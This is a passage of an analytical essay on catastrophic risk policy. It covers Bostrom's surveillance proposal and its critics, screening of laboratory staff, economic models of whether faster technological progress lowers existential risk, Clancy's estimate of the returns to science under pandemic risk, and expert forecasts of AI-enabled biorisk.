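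Caplan admits that these numbers are guesswork. If the Panopticon required a world government, and that raised the chance of lasting tyranny from 5 to 25 per cent, the Panopticon would have to lower the chance of an equally bad catastrophe by at least 20 percentage points to be worthwhile. Many catastrophes that meet Bostrom's definition of devastation would be less bad than a thousand years of tyranny, because civilization could recover from them. Surveillance within separate countries would carry less of the risk Caplan describes, but it would leave gaps for plotters to use.

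Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes on economics and technological progress, doubts that a global surveillance state would reduce catastrophic risk, even leaving aside its other drawbacks. He defends liberal institutions by pointing out that states caused some of the worst disasters in history inside their own borders, such as the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward and killed tens of millions. A state that had to stay in power forever to prevent catastrophe would have a reason to crush all dissent. It would also want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself, and might suppress harmless inventions that threatened its position. Tabarrok also does not think more power would make governments solve shared problems. Many can already end wasteful farm and fuel subsidies, but keep paying them because organized groups benefit.

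Tabarrok prefers to leave research decisions to many independent people, whose mistakes are easier for others to correct, and to rely on protective inventions such as vaccines and better masks. This is persuasive about most dangers, but it doesn't quite answer Bostrom on the worst ones, because if masks and vaccines gave enough protection against a weapon, it would not create a Type-1 vulnerability. Independent decisions also don't remove the unilateralist's curse.

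Bostrom has two replies to the fear of tyranny. First, engineers could design the system so that several independent bodies had to consent before anyone could use it, and so that officials saw only the information they needed. Second, a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one that a frightened government would otherwise start after an attack. The second reply is better, since governments tend to expand surveillance after attacks, as the United States did after September 11. But a frightened government could also misuse a system that already existed.

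### How often do plotters give themselves away?

Ordinary terrorists and mass killers often reveal their plans. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied 119 lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe. In 64 per cent of cases, the person had told friends or family that they intended to commit terrorism. The US Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) examined 173 attacks between 2016 and 2020 and found that about three quarters of the attackers had behaved in ways that worried other people.

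These figures show that warnings were available, but not how useful they would have been, because both studies began with known offenders and looked backwards. Many more people alarm their relatives and never attack anyone, so police who receive a report from a relative still have to work out whether it is serious.

*Building on Clues* (2010), by Kevin Strom and colleagues, examined 86 plots against American targets from 1999 to 2009, including foiled ones. Observations by police or the public led to the discovery of more than 80 per cent of the foiled plots. Plots by individuals reached execution nearly twice as often as plots by groups, which fits the earlier point that accomplices can give a plot away.

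Mass collection of data has a poorer record. After the September 11 attacks, the US National Security Agency secretly gathered records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The comparison is imperfect, because those records showed only who had called whom and when, while the Panopticon would collect far more and have software to interpret it. Still, the evidence so far favours making it easy for worried people to report someone and giving police time to follow up.

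None of this evidence comes from people who could have killed millions. A skilled biologist working alone might buy nothing unusual and tell nobody. But skilled people usually work in institutions, which can check them.

### Screening the few who have access

Bostrom makes an exception to his pessimism about motives for the first years of a new technology. If only people with special training in a particular type of laboratory can use it, they are few enough that closer screening of applicants could noticeably reduce the risk that a destructive person is among them. This would give time to introduce other protections before the technology became easy to use.

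Screening might have caught at least one attacker, the sender of the anthrax letters, if the FBI is right that it was Bruce Ivins. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed his medical records for a federal court and concluded, in findings published in 2011, that his long psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. The information was in his records, but nobody had followed it up.

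American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must now assess the suitability of staff who will have access to them, and federal agencies vet those staff too. Bostrom argues that countries don't coordinate their rules, so a dangerous person can look for a country with laxer ones. He also argues that the checks focus too much on access to biological samples when information and technology are increasingly the main concern.

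Stricter checks might not find many more dangerous people. In 2009, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, considered a national programme of psychological and other reliability checks. It advised against one because it found too little evidence that such checks identify dangerous insiders to justify the burden on research. There are too few known cases to say reliably which traits predict an attack. Strict checks might also discourage scientists from seeking treatment for depression, or from entering a field that develops vaccines.

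A more modest programme, limited to laboratories that handle the most dangerous organisms, avoids some of these problems. Laboratories can ask for the records they are already entitled to see, make it safe for staff to report threats by colleagues, and require two people to be present whenever anyone handles these organisms. Such rules affect thousands of people rather than the billions the Panopticon would affect. But they protect the public only as long as attackers need a job in one of these laboratories, which they would no longer need if AI could guide an outsider through the same work elsewhere.

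## Does faster progress shorten the dangerous period?

Many precautions, including vetting laboratory staff and giving defenders early access, mainly gain time. If the danger is temporary, people could also try to shorten it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the most detailed case for this in *Existential Risk and Growth*, arguing that faster progress across all technologies usually makes it less likely that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the risk for a while. They consider any human-made cause of extinction or an equally permanent loss, so deliberate misuse is only one of the dangers they cover.

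### The same dangers in less time

In their simplest model, the hazard rate, or the chance of catastrophe per year, depends only on the level of technology, A. This level covers everything people know how to do, so one level might include both a widespread ability to engineer pathogens and the vaccines and quarantines that limit them. The hazard rate at level A is δ(A), and the speed of progress, or how much A rises per year, is Ȧ.

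If A rises by two units a year, the world spends half a year on each unit. In general it spends 1/Ȧ years on each, so passing through one unit adds δ(A)/Ȧ to cumulative risk. Adding this up over every level from today's, A₀, gives

cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA, from A₀ to infinity

The sign ∫ means summing, and dA is a very small step in technology. Because Ȧ is in the denominator, moving faster through any range of technology lowers the total.

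Suppose A rises by one unit a year. The hazard rate is 0.1 per cent a year for the next 40 units, 0.6 per cent for the 50 after that, 0.1 per cent for another 100, and then practically zero. Cumulative risk is 0.04 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.44, and the chance of survival is 64 per cent. If the speed of progress permanently doubles, every term halves. Cumulative risk falls to 0.22, and the chance of survival rises to 80 per cent.

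People alive at the time might experience only the extra danger. At the original pace, cumulative risk over the first 40 years is 0.04. At double the pace, the worst stretch begins after 20 years and the 40-year risk is 0.14. Anyone who cares mainly about the next few decades therefore has a reason to prefer slower progress, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge.

The benefit also depends on staying ahead of the original schedule. If progress speeds up now but later slows until technology is back on that schedule, the world spends less time at some levels of technology and more at others. The total risk rises if the extra time is spent at the more dangerous levels.

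If the hazard rate never falls fast enough, cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. A temporary acceleration can then change only the date of the catastrophe, but a permanent one can sometimes make survival possible. Suppose the hazard rate is δ(A) = 1/A. Cumulative risk is infinite if A grows as 1 + t, where t is time, but it is only 1 if A grows as (1 + t)², which gives a 37 per cent chance of survival.

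In this model, stopping progress forever eventually leads to catastrophe, because the hazard rate stays constant and the cumulative risk keeps growing. Going backwards would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its 1924 state. The yearly risk might be much lower, but people would have to live through the invention of nuclear weapons and the standoffs that followed again.

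### Richer societies buy more safety

Nothing in the model so far implies that δ(A) will fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason why it might: as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and their lives more, so they become willing to pay more for safety. Risk could then rise and later fall, as some kinds of pollution have done. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a curve of that shape for inequality. Clancy (2023) calls the turning point a "pivot to safety" in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*.

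In this version, A is the most that society could consume. A planner, standing for an ideal government, chooses the fraction x that people actually consume and gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here δ̄ sets the overall scale, α measures how strongly technology raises the danger, and β measures how strongly sacrifice lowers it. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling A doubles the hazard rate, and halving x cuts it to a quarter. If people kept their consumption the same while technology doubled, x would halve, and the hazard rate would fall by half. The model assumes that β is larger than α, so holding consumption constant as technology grows always lowers the hazard rate. If β were not larger, people could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption shrink towards zero.

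How much consumption the planner gives up depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Each doubling of consumption divides the value of one more dollar by 2^γ. When γ is above 1, a 1 per cent rise in consumption is worth less as people get richer, while the future remains worth protecting. The planner therefore gives up more and more consumption and tolerates less and less risk.

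The chance of survival is above zero only if γ > 1. In that case, the hazard rate eventually falls by a steady percentage each year, which keeps cumulative risk finite. If γ = 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep cumulative risk finite. If γ < 1, it settles at a constant level above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use γ = 1.5, which they take as a central estimate from macroeconomics.

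If the planner expects growth to speed up, the hazard rate can also fall before technology advances. The future becomes more valuable, so it is worth sacrificing more today to protect it.

Their simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. By 2024 the hazard rate is 0.1 per cent a year, a figure they take from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. It peaks around 2049 and then declines. From 2024 onwards, the chance of surviving for ever is about 65 per cent. They then suppose that technology leaps ten years ahead overnight. The world skips the risk of those ten years:

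0.001 × (e^0.2 − 1)/0.02 ≈ 0.011

The fraction allows for the hazard rate rising by 2 per cent a year during the decade. Reducing cumulative risk by 0.011 multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.011, raising it by roughly 0.7 percentage points.

The 65 per cent figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, because several of the inputs were chosen to make the curve easy to see. The size of the gain from jumping a decade ahead is more informative. A 65 per cent chance of survival corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.43, so cutting the hazard rate by 2.6 per cent at every date would do as much good as the jump, which is far beyond anything a government could arrange.

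The planner also makes large sacrifices for safety, but none before the peak, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call a potentially unappealing feature. After the peak, with the simulation's inputs, the share of potential consumption that people actually consume (x) falls by at least 1.2 per cent a year, to less than a third by 2149. Even so, the hazard rate takes about 170 years to halve in the long run.

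The model is a poor argument against regulation, because in it progress lowers the risk largely by bringing severe regulation sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make this point themselves, and say their paper does not support opponents of heavy AI regulation such as the investor Marc Andreessen.

### Does the danger ever end?

The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) of civilizations that limit what their members may do with science and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), by the philosopher David Thorstad, defines the time of perils hypothesis as the view that existential risk will stay high for several centuries but drop to a low level if humanity survives them. The case for faster development depends on something like this hypothesis, because reaching a later stage of technology sooner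 does little good if the danger is just as great there.

Thorstad shows that the hypothesis requires the dangerous period to be short and the later risk to be very low. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving one century, 33 per cent for five, 11 per cent for ten and about one in 70,000 for fifty. If the risk then fell to 1 per cent a century, humanity could still expect to last only about another 10,000 years.

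Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false. Riley Harris's *Summary* (2023) of a later version of the paper sets out Thorstad's replies to three arguments for it. One argument is that wisdom will catch up with power. Thorstad answers that better coordination is unlikely to push the risk low enough, because some countries already contain about 15 per cent of the world's population, and that governments are unlikely to become much more patient than their voters. Another argument is that people will settle other planets, but he thinks this would give little protection against bioterrorism or hostile AI.

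Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best of the three, and makes three objections to it:

- The version he examined, from 2020, made risk a result of consumption, whereas the worst dangers come from technology itself. Bioterrorism, for example, becomes easier as people get better at making and distributing biological material.
- More work on safety may not reduce the danger enough. A system for deflecting asteroids, for instance, might also let someone aim one at the Earth.
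- Real governments may not do what the ideal planner would.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version answers the first objection fairly well, because technology now raises the hazard rate directly, whatever people consume. It answers the second much less well, because it assumes that β exceeds α, or in effect, that spending can always reduce risk faster than technology raises it. In the 2020 version, Aschenbrenner allowed that it might be impossible to avert an eventual catastrophe if the returns to research diminished quickly enough.

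The third objection is the most damaging. Leopold Aschenbrenner posted his first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), on the EA Forum, and the researcher Carl Shulman objected that it treats risk policy as a single decision by the whole world about how much consumption to trade for safety, which leaves out rivalry and failures to coordinate. The omission is large because a single world planner would have no reason to build nuclear weapons. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of speed. They cite an argument by Shulman and Elliott Thornley that actual policy is far from the best available, even for a government that cares little about the distant future.

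Some of Thorstad's critics question what would keep the risk high. Commenting on Harris's summary, Wei Dai argues that once people have discovered nearly everything, no new invention can surprise them, and they could build defences against every known danger. A lasting risk of 10 per cent a century would then require a threat with no affordable defence. Dai puts the chance of this at perhaps 20 per cent. Another commenter objects that Thorstad leaves out advanced AI, the main reason many people expect the danger to end.

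*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies differently, arguing that some suspected dangers are single trials, because the danger is either real or not and surviving another century does not run the trial again. This could apply to the danger that a pathogen capable of ending civilization is easy to make. If no simple recipe for one exists, waiting adds no risk from that source, however many people look for it. If a recipe does exist, the danger lasts until somebody builds a defence.

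Neither side has evidence that could settle the matter. But uncertainty about whether the danger will end weakens the case for speed without reversing it. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the hazard rate will eventually fall to zero, a balanced acceleration improves the odds of permanent survival in that 30 per cent of cases. In the rest, the odds stay at zero, but acceleration could bring the catastrophe sooner, which matters to everyone who would have lived in the meantime.

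### When safety has its own timetable

A balanced acceleration brings forward everything that affects the hazard rate, and real ones rarely do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which speed is disastrous. The hazard rate is technology multiplied by a second factor, which stands for laws, institutions and tools that improve with the passing of time and take no notice of how fast technology moves:

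δ = (1 + t)^k / (1 + t)²

The top line is technology, which grows at a rate set by k, and the bottom line is protection. For k below 1, the hazard rate summed over all time is 1/(1 − k), so the chance of survival is e^(−1/(1−k)).

| k | Technology at t = 3 (now = 1) | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.75 | 2.8 | 4 | 2% |
| 1 or more | 4 or more | infinite | 0 |

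The safest course in this model is to stop technological progress altogether (k = 0), although doing so made catastrophe certain in the first model. Protection keeps improving while technology stands still, so the world becomes safer every year. If t is measured in centuries, the hazard rate starts at about 1 per cent a year.

If k = 1, people would have no obvious warning. Their hazard rate would halve in the first century, halve again over the next two, and never stop falling, but it would fall too slowly for the cumulative hazard to stay finite.

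Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat this as one extreme and an ideal planner who immediately adjusts protection to technology as the other. The real world lies somewhere between. New vaccines come from the same laboratories as other new technology, and richer countries can afford more of them, but a treaty may take ten years to negotiate however fast technology advances.

The model's result depends on balanced progress, a condition that enthusiasts for growth tend to forget. AI is one technology among many, and speeding it up might bring forward weapons more than protection. The result therefore doesn't support the conclusion in *AI acceleration*, a Faster, Please! newsletter article on the model, that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves write that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well lower pandemic risk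 more than changing the speed of all research.

### Danger from the discovery itself

The analysis so far covers only state risk. To include transition risk, such as the danger of an untried virology experiment, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard rate by Ȧ^ζ, the speed of progress raised to the power ζ (zeta).

If progress doubles in speed, the hazard rate is multiplied by 2^ζ, but it lasts half as long. The total is therefore multiplied by 2^(ζ−1):

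| ζ | Effect of double speed on total risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | halves | only the level of technology matters |
| 0.5 | falls by 29% | one precaution partly covers several experiments |
| 1 | no change | each experiment has its own fixed risk |
| 2 | doubles | experiments overwhelm the inspectors |

The economist Charles Jones in effect assumes that ζ = 1. In *Life and Growth* (2016) he compares research to Russian roulette, because each discovery carries a small chance of disaster. Ten discoveries that each have a 1 per cent chance of ending civilization carry a total risk of 9.6 per cent, whether people make them in ten years or a hundred. The total risk depends on how many discoveries people make before they stop.

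Jones's later paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), models how long to keep using AI that speeds up growth but could cause extinction. In one example, AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing extinction. If γ = 1, the best policy is to use it for 40 years, which carries a one in three chance of extinction and otherwise makes consumption about 55 times as high. If γ = 2, extra wealth loses its value much sooner, and the best policy is to stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 per cent. If growth and yearly risk both doubled, the best policy would be to stop in half the time, with the same total risk. Jones argues that AI that helps people live longer justifies more risk than AI that only raises incomes.

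A policy response can make speed safer. Once the planner has begun making sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's inputs. This is because some precautions cover many experiments at once. A city that monitors its sewage for new viruses is protected against every laboratory nearby, so running the experiments at the same time makes the precaution cheaper per experiment. Protective equipment doesn't work like this, because each laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the effect. In the simulation, the sacrifices begin around 2049, and until then the threshold is still 1.

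In their December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider state risk and transition risk together and conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. According to passages quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business site, that rate can be finite if faster experimentation raises transition risk more than proportionally, but it stays positive as long as there is any state risk.

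Suppose, as an invented example, that crossing a stretch of technology at today's pace carries a state risk of 0.10 and a transition risk of 0.025, with ζ = 2. At m times the pace, the total risk is 0.10/m + 0.025m. This is 0.125 at today's pace, reaches its minimum of 0.10 at double the pace, and is back to 0.125 at four times the pace. If the state risk were only 0.001, the safest pace would be a fifth of today's. The safest pace can therefore be much slower than today's without being zero, a possibility missing from 2PM's claim to executives that risk "is outrun".

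Slowing down can also give people time to make each step less dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this for a company that builds ever more powerful AI and might lose control of it. Slower progress by itself makes things worse, because it adds months of state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. But if the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, and only then develops the same models at the original pace, the research makes every later step safer. In one scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Those figures rest on forecasters' judgements and on a minimum rate at which research produces safety, which nobody has measured. The model also concerns loss of control over AI rather than misuse by individuals. Still, it suggests that delay helps only if people use the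 time to reduce the danger, and that seems true of pathogens as well.

### Weapons in many hands

A weapon that thousands of people could make is a state risk, so the argument for reaching a defence sooner applies. Discovering the weapon is a separate event, which starts a period of exposure that lasts until a defence is in place. If scientists are going to identify a certain number of pandemic viruses anyway, identifying them faster doesn't change that number.

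A commenter in the EA Forum discussion *Existential risk and economic growth* expected the hazard rate to drop nearly to zero if growth halted for a thousand years, since nobody would be inventing new dangers. This seems too hopeful for deliberate misuse. People who already had the means would keep them, and their number, N, could grow as equipment got cheaper, students learned the techniques and companies published models they had already built. The hazard rate depends on how widely a technology has spread, which the first model leaves out, as well as on how advanced the best of it is. A halt would protect people mainly if they used it to build defences.

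The effect of speed depends largely on whether the defence still has to be discovered. Suppose that, at today's pace, the weapon needs W more years of research and the defence needs R. After that the defence takes I years to manufacture and install, which faster research does not shorten. If all research moves m times as fast and installation starts as soon as the defence exists,

years of exposure = I + (R − W)/m

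When R is larger than W, people are waiting for a discovery, so faster progress shortens the time they are exposed. If R is smaller, the defence is already on its way, and faster progress mostly makes the weapon available sooner.

| | Today's pace | Double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Defence not yet discovered (W = 10, R = 20, I = 5) | 15 years | 10 years |
| Defence already known (W = 10, R = 0, I = 15) | 5 years | 10 years |

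At a hazard rate of 2 per cent a year, doubling the pace cuts cumulative risk from 0.30 to 0.20 in the first case and raises it from 0.10 to 0.20 in the second. A vaccine that works against whole families of viruses falls under the first case. Respirators, ventilation, laws on DNA orders and perhaps germicidal lamps fall under the second. Faster science would therefore not bring several of the most dependable protections against a pandemic weapon much sooner.

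The Kuznets curve could help here, because greater wealth might speed up installation. But the price is often low already. The stock of respirators for 50 million essential workers described earlier would cost about $1.5 billion, which many governments could afford now. If they have not bought it, lack of money is probably not the reason, and making them richer might not change their minds. An attack or a near miss might persuade them, but its timing would not depend on their wealth.

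Civilization would survive an attack that killed ten thousand people, so the risk from attacks of this size can be measured by how many to expect over a fixed period. Faster progress can reduce that number even if the hazard rate never falls to zero. Suppose that technology leaps ahead by ten years, skipping a decade in which the chance of an attack is 2 per cent a year. Over the next century, people then spend ten more years at whatever level of risk comes at the end. If that risk is 0.5 per cent a year, the leap prevents 0.15 attacks on average. If it is 4 per cent, because the means of attack have spread without the defences, the leap adds 0.2.

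Governments can act on the second row of the table without knowing which of these futures is coming. If they wait for the weapon to appear before they start installing a known defence, the exposure lasts fifteen years at either pace. If they start today, it lasts five years at the present pace and ten at double. If they also finished the work in five years, there would be no exposure at either pace.

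## Do the benefits of faster science outweigh the help it gives attackers?

Faster science also makes people healthier and richer, which a comparison of hazard rates leaves out. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) comes closest to directly estimating whether those benefits outweigh the danger. Matt Clancy, an economist then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether grants that made scientific institutions more productive could do more harm than good by letting individuals design deadly viruses sooner.

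### A year without science

Clancy imagines pausing science for one year. The pause would leave people slightly poorer and less healthy in later years, but it would also delay by a year the start of the period in which small groups can make engineered pandemics. The value of a year of science is the difference in total human welfare between the world without the pause and the world with it.

He introduces the idea with a parent whose child will be born just as the danger begins. From then on, everyone has an extra chance d each year of dying in an engineered pandemic. The parent can't prevent this but can delay it by a year, by stopping science for a year. If a lifetime is worth U, the extra year of danger costs dU for the child and another dU for the grandchild, who will never be born if the child dies. In return, science improves the grandchild's life by a fraction x through higher income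 and y through better health. Science is worth having if

2d < x + y

Clancy puts x at 0.125 per cent and y at 0.261 per cent, so the parent should let science continue as long as d is below about 0.19 per cent a year. With eight billion people in the world, that threshold is roughly 15 million deaths a year.

### The full model

The full model adds up the welfare of everyone alive, year by year, with and without the pause. A year of healthy life at today's income counts as 2 units, and welfare rises with the natural logarithm of income. One extra year of healthy life is therefore worth as much as raising 200 people's incomes by 1 per cent for a year.

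| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance each year that past trends stop applying | 2% | Mostly a panel's estimates of when transformative AI will arrive |
| Start of the danger | In 15 years | Tournament forecasts |
| Delay before science benefits the average person | 74 years | 20 years from discovery to technology, 54 to spread worldwide |
| Yearly income growth from technology | 1%, or 0.75% for the one year the pause affects | Growth records, patents and judgement |
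| Share of health gains due to science | 56% | Half by assumption, the rest through income |
| Yearly spending on science | $357 billion | Basic research in 2019 |

The danger arrives long before the benefits because an engineered virus could cross the world in weeks, whereas new technology takes decades to reach most people. Clancy also gives less weight to later years, because by then the world may have changed too much for past trends to be a guide. He discounts welfare by 2 per cent a year, so welfare in year 15 counts for 74 per cent of its full value and welfare in year 74 for 22 per cent. He chose a high rate because it favours the pause.

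### What the forecasters said

Clancy takes d from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, only 14 of whom specialized in biosecurity. They forecast alone, then debated within their own group, then in mixed teams, and could revise their answers after each stage. The organizers rewarded accuracy on questions with answers due by 2030, and on some questions also rewarded participants for predicting what others would say.

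| Median forecast for engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Kill over 1% of humanity by 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| Kill over 1% by 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| Kill over 1% by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Kill over 10% by 2100 | 0.85% | 4% |
| Cause extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| **Clancy's estimates from these forecasts** | | |
| Added risk of death per person per year (d) | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
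| Added risk of extinction per year | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |

According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the organizers asked about extinction from pathogens only in a separate survey, for fear of spreading dangerous information. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. But between the tournament's first and last surveys, the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction fell from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, while the experts' stayed at 1 per cent.

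To estimate d from these forecasts, Clancy first removed the effect of transformative AI and other catastrophes, either of which would end the period he is modelling. He then assumed that the risk jumps once, in about 2037 or 2038, and stays at the new level. He also assumed that pandemics killing between 1 and 10 per cent of humanity kill 2 per cent on average, and that worse ones short of extinction kill 20 per cent. He admits that the forecasts are only weak evidence that the risk will rise at all.

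In a world of eight billion people, his two values of d amount to about 170,000 and 3.1 million expected deaths a year. More than half of the experts' figure comes from the small chance that everyone dies.

### The results

Clancy compares a dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A return of 48 means that the dollar spent on science adds 48 times as much welfare. He calculates the returns with two models of health. In the simpler one, a lost year of science permanently lowers population growth, which makes the health benefits of science enormous. He prefers the more realistic one, in which the number of births stays constant and health gains shrink over time, and settles on a return of about 60 (his summary says 70).

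| | Return, simple health | Return, realistic health |
|---|---|---|
| No danger | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters' d | 326 | 68 |
| Experts' d | 239 | 48 |
| Value of d at which the return is zero | 0.15% | 0.13% |

These returns include pandemic deaths but not the loss of civilization's longer future. On that basis, science is strongly worthwhile whichever forecasts are right. In the realistic version with the experts' d, higher income adds 39, better health adds 23, and their combination adds 4, while the extra year of danger subtracts 18.

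Clancy does not count deaths from pandemics that kill less than 1 per cent of humanity (about 80 million people), which leaves out attacks that kill thousands or even millions. But even using the experts' forecasts, those smaller attacks would have to kill more than 7 million additional people a year on average to reverse the result.

The starting date of the danger also makes little difference. In the simple version, if the danger began next year instead of in 15 years, the return would fall from 239 to 227, about 5 per cent, under the experts' forecasts and from 326 to 325 under the superforecasters'. A pause spares people one year of danger whenever the danger starts. An earlier start only adds the years in between, which the people saved by the pause would also have lived through.

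### How much is the future worth?

Extinction would also destroy any welfare people might have enjoyed after the present era. Clancy measures the value of that future in years of the world's present welfare, and calculates how large that value must be before a pause becomes the better choice. The following results use the experts' forecasts and the realistic health model.

A dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 adds 1/50,000 of a unit of welfare, so the net benefit of a year of science is

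48 × $357 billion / $50,000 ≈ 343 million units

Eight billion people at 2 units each enjoy about 16.1 billion units a year. The benefit is therefore 0.021 years of the world's present welfare, or about eight days. The extra year of danger adds a 0.0229 per cent chance of losing the future, so the two are equal when the future is worth

0.021 / 0.000229 ≈ 93 years

Clancy's fuller formula gives a break-even value of 95 years. With the superforecasters' figures, the benefit is 0.030 years, but the extinction risk is so much lower that the break-even value is about 19,000 years. The simple health model raises the two break-even values to 472 and 91,000 years.

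The two groups' estimates of the benefit differ by less than half, but their estimates of the extinction risk differ by a factor of 143. Nearly all of their disagreement about whether to speed up science therefore comes from this one very small probability. If the superforecasters had kept their original estimate of 0.1 per cent, their threshold would be about 1,900 years instead of 19,000.

People can also reasonably disagree about how much to value the future. In 2023, US government guidance on cost-benefit analysis recommended discounting the most distant effects by 1.1 per cent a year. At that rate, a future with today's population and 1 per cent yearly income growth is worth about 130 years of present welfare. With the experts' forecasts, that value favours a pause under the realistic health model but not under the simple one. Someone who gives future people full weight and expects civilization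 to last another 50,000 years would prefer a pause under the realistic model even with the superforecasters' forecasts.

### Would a pause delay the danger by a whole year?

Clancy assumes that a year's pause delays the danger by a full year but loses only a quarter of a year's income growth from technology, because engineers would keep using older discoveries. This may considerably overstate the case for a pause, since attackers could keep using older discoveries too. If the pause delayed the danger by only a quarter of a year, it would avert only a quarter as much extinction risk, and the experts' threshold would rise from 95 years to around 400.

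A pause might not delay the danger, because the necessary biology may already be published and attackers may need only better AI to use it. AI companies do most of their research outside the academic institutions that Clancy's pause would affect. If the danger has already begun and a pause can't postpone it, the return under the experts' forecasts is 305 in the simple model, compared with 227 if a pause could still delay it by a year. Clancy thinks that if the experts are right about the scale of the danger, there is an even chance that it no longer depends on new discoveries in basic biology.

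These figures are averages over all of science, so they are of little use in judging a project to identify pandemic viruses, which could bring most of the danger with few of the benefits. For this reason, Clancy treats gain-of-function research as an exception to his general advice. He also quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that useful and harmful research are too closely related for anyone to keep them apart for more than perhaps a decade. Clancy answers that keeping them apart for even a few years could be valuable if transformative AI is coming soon.

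### Could science also reduce the danger?

In the main model, science brings the danger sooner but does not reduce it. Clancy also tests a version in which a year of better science reduces d by 0.26 per cent, about as much as a year of science reduces ordinary mortality. This raises the benefit under the experts' forecasts by only 6 per cent. The reduction would have to be about 2 per cent to cancel the added risk of extinction, because the dangerous period has a 2 per cent chance of ending each year. It therefore lasts about fifty years on average, and one more year adds about a fiftieth to the total exposure.

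Faster science would help much more if it could also end the danger sooner, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Clancy finds some support for this in how quickly researchers respond to a crisis. Roughly 5 per cent of new papers after May 2020 were about Covid. The forecasters also seem to expect the danger to fade. After Clancy's adjustment for AI and other catastrophes, the experts' answers imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1 per cent of humanity rises to 0.41 per cent between 2030 and 2050, then falls to 0.13 per cent. It is unclear how much of that fall the forecasters credit to science. And a rush of research after the first attack would come too late if that attack ended civilization.

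Clancy combines these doubts in a rough calculation. He gives the experts a one in four chance of being right. He also assumes an even chance that it is not too late for science to affect the danger, and an even chance that science can't reduce it. The product is a 6 per cent chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He recommends that funders pursue faster science and lower risk as separate goals, with more weight on the first.

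He declines to calculate an overall verdict because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. With his preferred return of 60, though, a 6 per cent chance of adding the experts' extinction risk outweighs the benefits once the value of the future passes a threshold of just under 2,000 years. This calculation leaves out the equally likely case in which the experts are right, it is not too late, and science reduces the danger. If science reduced extinction risk in that case by as much as it raised it in the bad case, the two would cancel out. The 6 per cent figure is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, but it doesn't show that a pause would be better.

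### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

The tournament ended the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Forecasters have since answered direct questions about AI and pandemics. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports the views of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters on the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute later asked 77 superforecasters and experts about the risk in 2028 of an outbreak that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. It asked them again after they learned that chatbots had not significantly helped novices in the laboratory trial, and 65 replied.

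| Median forecast | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Experts in the first survey | 0.3% |
| The same experts, if AI reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| Second survey, before the trial result | 0.3% |
| Second survey, after the trial result | 0.2% |
| Second survey, if a later trial found a fivefold uplift | 0.7% |

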